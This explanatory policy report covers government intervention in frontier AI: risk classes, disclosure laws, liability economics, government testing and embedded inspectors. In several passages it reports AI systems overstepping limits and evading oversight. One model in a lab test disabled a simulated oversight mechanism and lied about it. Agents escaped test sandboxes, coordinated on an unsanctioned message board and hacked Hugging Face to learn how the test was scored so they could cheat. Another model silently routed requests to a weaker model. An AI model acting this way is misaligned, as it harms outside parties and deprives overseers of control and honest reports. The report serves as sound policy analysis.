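# Government Intervention and Access Controls for Catastrophic Risks from Advanced AI

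## What counts as government intervention in AI, and which risks is it meant to reduce?

Government intervention in artificial intelligence (AI) means any state action that changes how companies build, release or run AI systems. It ranges from asking a company what it plans to build to taking over the company or forbidding the work. Access controls are a form of intervention that determines who may use a given system, and from when. Governments also regulate everyday uses of AI, such as in hiring or lending, and prosecute people who commit crimes with it. Measures against catastrophic risk instead target the most powerful systems and the companies that make them. A catastrophic risk here is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, vast economic damage or lasting loss of human control.

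### Frontier models and who holds them

Most of these measures concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models (able to write, program and answer questions rather than do a single job) whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 would therefore not count as one now. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis published in August 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Because so many frontier developers are American, US government decisions have an unusually large effect.

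What a state can do about these models depends partly on how companies make them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the process in stages. A model is a large network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The developer first gathers and cleans a huge amount of text, images or audio. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training refines the model, for example by rewarding outputs the developer wants and penalizing others. Finally, the developer adds other software around the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers, or tools that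 let the model browse the web.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the developer cannot fully predict what behavior training will produce. This is why so much of the policy debate is about testing. Companies also use some models internally that outsiders know little about.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and what a government can control depends on who has that file. Usually the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which connects other companies' software to the model. Every request passes through the developer's system, so the developer can filter it, record it, close the customer's account, or switch the model off for everyone. A government can get any of this done by ordering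 one company to do it.

When a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model unobserved, leave out the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues stress that such releases have benefits for research and business, particularly for people with few resources, but also that nobody can recall the model afterwards. An order to the developer would not affect copies that others already have. The last good time to control these models is therefore just before publication.

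Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that only the thief gains access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. A developer can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights by training a weaker model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

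### Three classes of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, and warn that a risk may belong to more than one category.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would provide such help, and it remains hard to say how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop an attacker who had good instructions.

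In a malfunction, the system does harm that its developer or user did not intend. Most malfunctions are mundane, like invented facts or faulty code. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what it had done. Because the instruction encouraged extreme behavior, the test is better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do. On evidence up to December 2025, the reviewers judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities for a real loss of control. That judgment soon looked dated, as by August 2026 the Center for American Progress was writing of "numerous recently disclosed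 rogue model hacking incidents".

Systemic risk comes from the spread of AI through the economy and society, and it needs neither a villain nor a fault. The standard example is work. Several studies found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had declined since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations held steady or gained; research in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI exposure and overall employment. (The European Union's AI Act attaches the phrase "systemic risk" to something else, the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which is closer to what this field means by catastrophic risk.)

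Misuse can be catastrophic if it causes an epidemic or a crippling attack on infrastructure, though other misuse, such as a scam with a cloned voice, is not. Among malfunctions, loss of control is the clear example of a catastrophic risk. Systemic risk is harder to classify. Some economists expect AI to have modest effects on jobs, while others argue that AI able to outdo people at nearly every task would severely reduce wages and employment, which would be vast economic damage. But that damage would probably come through ordinary, lawful use of models that work as intended, so testing models for dangerous abilities or vetting their users would do little to prevent it.

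American policy has focused mainly on misuse and loss of control. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, gives three examples of dangers that make a model a national security concern: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful automated hacking; and evading human control through deception. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under that wording, a model that hacked poorly but could help a novice obtain a pathogen would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling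 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as part of an apparent shift in focus from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

### The range of measures

A state can step in when someone acquires the chips, during training, while the developer uses the model internally, at release, or once the model is in operation. From lightest to heaviest, the main measures are these:

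| Measure | What the state does | Where it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Has developers report what they are training, how they protect the weights and what their tests found | Any point, from large chip clusters to operation |
| Testing | Examines a model for dangerous abilities or behavior, or has outside experts do so | Mainly between training and release; also during internal use |
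| Staged access | Has the developer give the model to a small vetted group first, and to everyone only later or never | Release |
| License | Forbids a developer to train, release or export a model without permission | Before training, release or export |
| Emergency stop order | Orders a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a running model | Operation, including internal use |
| State ownership | Owns the developer or runs the project itself | Every point |
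| Prohibition | Forbids some kinds of development outright | Chips and training, before the model exists |

The ranking is rough because a two-day stop order burdens a developer less than a license that is never granted, and a ban on one narrow kind of training might affect almost no one. The lighter measures can also take the form of voluntary requests. Their weakness, as the Congressional Research Service notes, is that a major developer can decline. How free a company is to do so depends on what else the government could do to it.

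The strongest measures can overlap. Hastings-Woodhouse, who studies how the United States might run a single national project to build AI that equals people in every cognitive field, suggests that the project might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept national defense contracts and direct where materials and services go. The project might take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would in effect be a ban, even though the government had not nationalized any company. She adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

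When a government intervenes matters as much as how heavily it does so. Rules on release can't prevent harm that happens earlier, and Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such harm could occur: a thief takes the weights of a model in internal use, the developer's own staff misuse it, or a sufficiently powerful model copies itself off the company's hardware before training has finished. The last is a scenario, and she documents no case of it. A government that took any of the three seriously would want some view inside the company well before release.

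Acting early also has drawbacks. Before training, there is no model to test, so officials must rely on a proxy such as the planned amount of computing. Bengio and colleagues call the broader problem the "evidence dilemma": acting too soon may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. Much of the disagreement over the table's lower rows stems from which of these mistakes people fear more.

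### From promises to a reporting duty, and back

The American government started with voluntary promises from AI companies. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, and the White House described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". The commitments did not set a standard that systems had to meet in testing or a penalty for companies that broke their promises.

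Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, he directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing potentially dangerous models or intended to. They had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. Until the department wrote its own criteria, the reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 operations of training compute. No company needed permission, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that none ever had to run a particular test. She nevertheless counts the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked it in the White House's *Initial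 Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), as one of 78 entries. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance".

The same president changed course on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to covered frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order expressly authorizes no license requirement. Ten days later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), his administration ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut both off for every customer.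 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by June 30.

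## Why not leave safety to the companies that build AI?

Apart from Biden's short-lived reporting duty and the restrictions of June 2026, the US government has mostly let developers decide how safe a model must be before people use it. There is a reasonable case for keeping it that way, because developers know their models better than anyone else and a disaster could ruin their companies. Anyone who wants the government to do more has to explain why that knowledge and incentive aren't enough.

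*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was an early and detailed attempt to answer this question. Its contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although they did not necessarily agree with every claim. The paper supports self-regulation as a first step but predicts that it will fall short, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, deployed models are hard to make safe, and models spread.

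### Why careful developers can still fail

A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have appeared abruptly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Even without them, developers can miss abilities, because a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than any developer could test. People also keep finding ways to improve what a finished model can do. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do things it can't do alone. A test before release therefore measures what the testers managed to get the model to do, and later users may get it to do more.

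Developers train released models to refuse harmful requests, but some users find wordings that get around the refusals. Requests also often don't reveal whether the user intends harm. A company might want persuasive copy for an internal newsletter, and a propagandist might want much the same text for a disinformation campaign. Stricter filters block more propagandists but also more legitimate users. Someone has to decide how much misuse to accept in exchange for a useful product, and a company that earns money when people use its model has a reason to be lenient.

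Models also spread, and running one costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues give several examples. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. The next month, a Stanford team used LLaMA and sample outputs from an OpenAI model to build a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Other researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in about two years. Anderljung and colleagues warn that such cases may not be typical and that some were beneficial. Still, the examples suggest that one cautious company can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it.

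All of this shows that safety is hard, but that alone doesn't justify government intervention, because officials can't test every possible task either. Justifying intervention also requires showing that what is best for the company differs from what is best for everyone else.

### Who pays when a release goes wrong

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock, argues that the gravest risks of advanced AI, including those to national security and democratic stability, are externalities, and that markets handle them poorly.

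A hypothetical firm has $500 billion in assets. Releasing a new model would earn it $20 billion, but the model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion (less if victims might fail to prove their case). That is less than the $20 billion it would earn, so it releases the model.

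A firm can take a risk that is bad for society without anyone there being reckless or wrong about the odds. In this example, the firm would hold back only if the chance of disaster were above 4%, whereas society loses from anything above 0.2% if the firm's profit is the only benefit. But if customers gained more than $80 billion beyond what they paid, the release would be worth its risk to society as a whole. The example also ignores that executives would have to live through the disaster too, and might refuse to run such a risk however large the profit.

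The law might be able to fix the firm's incentives without telling it how to build AI. Two options are compulsory insurance and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. Suppose the firm could spend $6 billion on extra safety work that cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. This would be worthwhile for society, since it removes $90 billion of expected harm. The table shows what the firm would expect to pay under four rules, assuming an insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

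| Rule | Expected cost without the safety work | Expected cost with it | What the firm does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victims must prove fault, and have an even chance of doing so | $2.5 billion | $6.25 billion | Releases without the work |
| Strict liability | $5 billion | $6.5 billion | Releases without the work |
| Strict liability plus compulsory insurance for $1 trillion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion | Does the work, then releases |
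| Strict liability plus compulsory insurance for $10 trillion | $100 billion | $16 billion | Does the work, then releases |

Strict liability doubles what the firm expects to pay but can't raise it above $5 billion. It works much better for harm the firm could afford to pay for. If the worst case were $400 billion, the firm would face the whole expected cost. Insurance raises the limit because the premium reflects harm to other people. On these numbers, insuring a tenth of the harm would be enough to get the safety work done.

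That result favors insurance, but it depends on an insurer that has $1 trillion, can price an event that has never happened, and can tell whether the firm did the safety work properly. With less than $1 trillion, the insurer would only replace the firm's ceiling with its own. If it couldn't judge the safety work, it would charge $10 billion either way, and the firm would skip the work because doing it would save only $4.5 billion. The firm also wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because it would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. A government would have to require the insurance and set the amount. Even then, no payout could make up for mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

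A victim may also struggle to hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for harm. Anderljung and colleagues note that courts can more easily hold someone responsible for building a narrow dangerous model, such as one that searches for toxic compounds, because that developer intended the harm or at least foresaw it.

### Racing, and knowing more than the regulator

Even a firm that wants to do the safety work may worry that a competitor will release first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats this as a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all were careful but each expects to lose by being careful alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the rivalry in similar terms in November 2026, calling it a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing", according to NPR's *Anthropic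 says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Blaming the race is convenient for an executive whose company made its own choices, but if Altman is even partly right, good intentions at one company won't solve the problem.

Felstead proposes a milder remedy than most regulation, in which the government would offer official guidance and legal safe harbors for safety cooperation between developers. Developers could test one another's models, tell each other about accidents, or agree to pause if a model crossed some danger line. But agreements between rivals to hold back products may violate competition law, and even a mistaken fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. The government's own rules may therefore be making the race worse. Felstead's proposal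 would still give the state a role, but it would remove an obstacle rather than add a duty.

Developers also see failed tests and near misses that officials never hear about. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that run critical infrastructure. No regulator could have required this restriction or stopped the company from releasing the model widely. The commentary accepts that Anthropic's choice was reasonable but objects that the public had to rely on the company's goodwill.

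Supporters of self-regulation can cite the same case, because the company held back a valuable product when nobody was forcing it to. This supports their view, but one decision by one company is weak evidence of what a less cautious rival would do with a similar model. The knowledge gap also weakens the argument for detailed regulation, since officials who know less than the developer may well demand the wrong precautions.

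### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from isolated environments where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

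The damage was small and nowhere near catastrophic. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incident still bears on whether to leave safety to companies, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid it and lost control of its agents anyway. No criminal was directing the agents, and the victim was an outside company that had no say in OpenAI's precautions. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI was using only internally, so rules that applied only at release would not have covered it.

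OpenAI let outsiders investigate what had happened, on terms it had agreed with them. The three investigators spent a total of six days on its premises, according to the opening of their report as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt praises OpenAI for providing about 1,300 transcripts and says METR took no payment. But the agreement covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. It left out what a regulator would most want to know, which is how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies and was calling for independent investigations of the most serious ones.

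California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his view that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted more than 80 to investigators. If true, that is strong evidence that voluntary disclosure gives officials and customers too favorable an impression. An OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling out one company for a challenge every major lab had identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

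The penalties in the suit are small compared with the sums in the liability example. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, though it might count differently and reach far more. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which are probably the demands a company of its size would worry about.

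Another weakness of self-regulation is that a company can rewrite its own promises, as Anthropic's record shows. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when it will strengthen safeguards or slow development. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a charge by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that Anthropic dropped the policy's unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Such a commitment matters most when rivals are pressing ahead, which is also when it is hardest to keep. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects more broadly that the policy always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots already do.

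On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it "is not a safe AI company". The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

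Responding to safety critics, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful. After an employee resigned over safety concerns in September, the company had told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. On the day of the share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new promise that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

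A thousand signatures show that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that its models are more dangerous than its rivals' models. They also aren't a vote for regulation, since the signers accuse Anthropic, among other things, of lobbying for rules that would serve itself. The February change is better evidence against leaving safety to the companies, because Anthropic could drop its commitments without anyone's permission, and could do the same with Amodei's new promise.

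The company does have one internal check that many businesses lack, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But NPR notes that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders join them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School worries that founders and employees might side against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. The workforce holds an estimated $232 billion of equity, and employees other than founders could start selling some of their shares on the first day of trading.

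Amodei wrote in a September essay that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, though building it too fast would be reckless. If he is right, a careful company could make things worse by pausing alone. That is a serious concern, but an odd reason to leave safety to companies, because the natural solution is a rule that also binds the company's rivals.

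### The case for leaving them alone

The liability example makes self-regulation look worse than it is because it includes only what a court could take from a company. A developer can also lose customers and staff over an accident that harms almost nobody, so it has a reason to take care long before a disaster. Winter and Bullock, who do not favor a market-only approach, accept that companies have strong incentives to avoid failures that would damage their reputations and prompt regulation. They also think the companies' voluntary commitments reflect some genuine concern.

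Customers can also get companies to change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was passing some requests about developing frontier models to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, without telling the user. After a backlash, the company told Fortune (2026) that users would now see each time this happened. No agency had to investigate or write a rule. OpenAI likewise announced tighter isolation and more monitoring months before California sued.

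This kind of pressure is strongest when customers can see the fault and are the ones harmed by it, as was the case once the hidden downgrades became public. Customers neither see nor suffer from a near miss in a laboratory that a company keeps secret, and the people who might die in an AI-assisted epidemic may not be customers of any AI company.

Defenders of the status quo can also argue that many existing laws already apply to AI companies. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026 for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. Neither Florida nor California needed a new statute on frontier models to bring its case. A court can also examine what actually happened, while a regulator writing rules in advance has to guess. But an attorney general who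 sues a developer is acting for the state, so this is an argument against new rules for AI, not against government involvement in general. Relying on lawsuits also has the same weakness as strict liability, because a court can't collect $10 trillion from a company that has $500 billion.

The objection that early rules will be bad, one half of the evidence dilemma, seems harder to answer. Winter and Bullock warn that such rules may also stifle useful work or drive development to countries with less oversight. They particularly criticize the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act decisively against a possible catastrophe before the science is settled. If nobody knows what the danger will look like, officials can't use the principle to decide what to regulate.

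The safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 start with thorough tests for dangerous abilities. That was sensible advice, but the July attack on Hugging Face came out of such a test. A law that required more testing without also requiring secure places to do it could have led to more escapes. Anderljung and colleagues also said that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for legal use, and they suggested 10^26 operations of training compute only as a first marker.

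Ignorance counts heavily against detailed technical rules. It counts much less against asking developers what they know, because the answers would reduce the ignorance.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock base their proposal on this difference. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while building the ability to regulate well, so that they can respond to whatever happens. Their argument rests on five assumptions: AI capable of transforming society could arrive within about ten years; its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance; nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it; it will eventually need some governance because it has military as well as civilian uses; and competent institutions take a long time to build.

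The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, because a government could wait until the danger was clear if it then needed only a few weeks to hire experts and write good rules. If it needs years, waiting for certainty means acting too late.

Proposals for government intervention would have developers report to government and would protect employees who reveal dangers to officials. Allied governments would share what they learn. Legal definitions would be easy to update, so that regulators could replace outdated thresholds. Governments would also build the capacity to test models before release, under voluntary and mandatory schemes, and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights. Requiring a license to release a model would go well beyond these measures.

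Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would place a negligible burden on companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. That seems right for whistleblower protection and for hiring government experts, but it is less obvious for mandatory tests, which take up staff time and could delay a release. They also go too far in saying that virtually anything a government does to improve the odds even slightly would be worth the cost, since a badly run program could leak the secrets it collects or give officials a new means of pressure.

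The more basic problem is that preparation doesn't change the firm's calculation. A government with excellent information but no power to act would know the odds were 1% and still be unable to stop the hypothetical firm from releasing its model. The proposal therefore depends on someone recognizing when preparation is no longer enough. Some will think 700 agents attacking an outside company was a clear enough signal. Others will point to the five datasets and say that the companies, their customers and the courts are dealing with the problem.

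## How can a government learn what a model can do before it is released?

A government has three main ways to learn about a model that the public can't use yet. It can require the developer to disclose what it knows, have government experts test the model, or rely on third-party inspectors who work inside the company. In the United States, only disclosure is compulsory for most frontier developers, and state law imposes that duty. Testing and inspection still depend largely on the companies' consent.

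### Disclosure

The best-known disclosure laws are California's S.B. 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and the European Union's AI Act. The EU also has a code of practice that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, covers these and several similar measures up to June 2026. All of them call for a developer to write a safety framework describing the dangers the developer looks for and how it will respond. The developer must also publish the framework (sometimes with parts removed), assess its models for dangerous abilities, and reduce the risks it finds.

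The details differ more:

| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main companies covered | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Much the same, after amendments | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
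| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

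The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, and its officials can add smaller models they consider dangerous. CSIS points out that the EU also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. American bills generally cover only catastrophes that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe a fine of $600 million in Europe, but only $1 million for a single violation in California.

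These laws give officials limited advance warning. In California, a developer's report on a new model is due when the model is released, so the state has no time to study the report first. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The EU learns of a model earlier, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the computing threshold. The notice may come while the model is still in training, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do.

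California's definition of an incident leaves another gap. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could therefore argue that this law did not require it to report the attack, even though it was the kind of early warning officials would want.

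Disclosure also relies on developers to describe their own conduct, and they may leave things out. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI omitted most of its incidents from its public disclosures. An independent evaluator could check a developer's account, but legislators have been reluctant to require one. According to CSIS, both American laws included such a requirement at some point in drafting, but it was later removed. The final versions only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's newly approved S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation. The EU Act does not, although its code asks signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

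### Government testing

A government can test a model itself rather than rely on the developer's account of the results. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both then under earlier names, jointly tested OpenAI's o1, a model now long out of date, in December 2024.

OpenAI gave both institutes access to o1 for a limited time before its release. The testers set it tasks in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. For hacking, the American team used 40 public challenges, in which a model has to recover a hidden piece of text by, for example, exploiting a flawed program or breaking a cipher. The team gave the same challenges to earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. o1 solved 18 of the 40 (45%), while the best of the earlier models solved 14 (35%). The institutes told OpenAI their findings before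 the release. They also published a report.

Four extra challenges is a small difference, and any of the models might have seen solutions to public challenges during training. Comparing a model with its predecessors can show whether it adds to the danger, but not whether it could do the work of a skilled criminal, so the UK institute also sorts hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In a December 2025 review of its tests of more than 30 models, it found that leading models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

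Testers can also measure how well a model's safeguards work. In September 2025, CAISI published a test of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. DeepSeek had published the weights, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to run the test. But the test came too late to inform a decision about release, because anyone could already use the model.

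Anyone who wants to examine an unreleased American model needs the developer's agreement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the assessments METR has done since March 2023, when it examined GPT-4 and Claude. All those it did in 2025 without a company's involvement were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, and CAISI renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Together, the agreements give the government a way to test models from all three leading American developers. They remain voluntary, as is the review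 framework that Trump created by executive order in June.

CAISI's lack of legal power limits what it can learn. According to Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, it has no mandate to make companies report incidents or to enforce anything. Its direction also changes with the administration. Axios reports that CAISI was expected to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, though it continued testing. Axios also reports that a new director, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days.

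The access testers get also matters a great deal. Mehta proposes multiplying each hour of testing by two weights, one for the tester's independence and one for access. Full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1, the ability to retrain the model 0.7, and ordinary use through an API 0.2. For fully independent testers, 1,000 hours through an API would count as 200 hours, less than 250 hours with full access. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, so the exact totals are only illustrative. But the measure would make it harder for a company to advertise thousands of hours of outside testing when the testers had little more access than an ordinary customer.

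### Inspectors inside the companies

Even very good access to a finished model would have been little help in July, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face long before outside tests usually begin. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this example to argue for embedded examiners, outside inspectors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior and would like to do this work itself, argues that much of the risk arises while companies use models internally. The risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. Testers who have only the final model can't examine the internal use or the procedures.

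For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting inspectors on an ongoing basis, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

Anthropic went first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Inspectors are meant to see the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the main terms for the six METR staff involved.

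OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe arrangements that are narrower than Anthropic's:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
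| Access | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models for internal use only |
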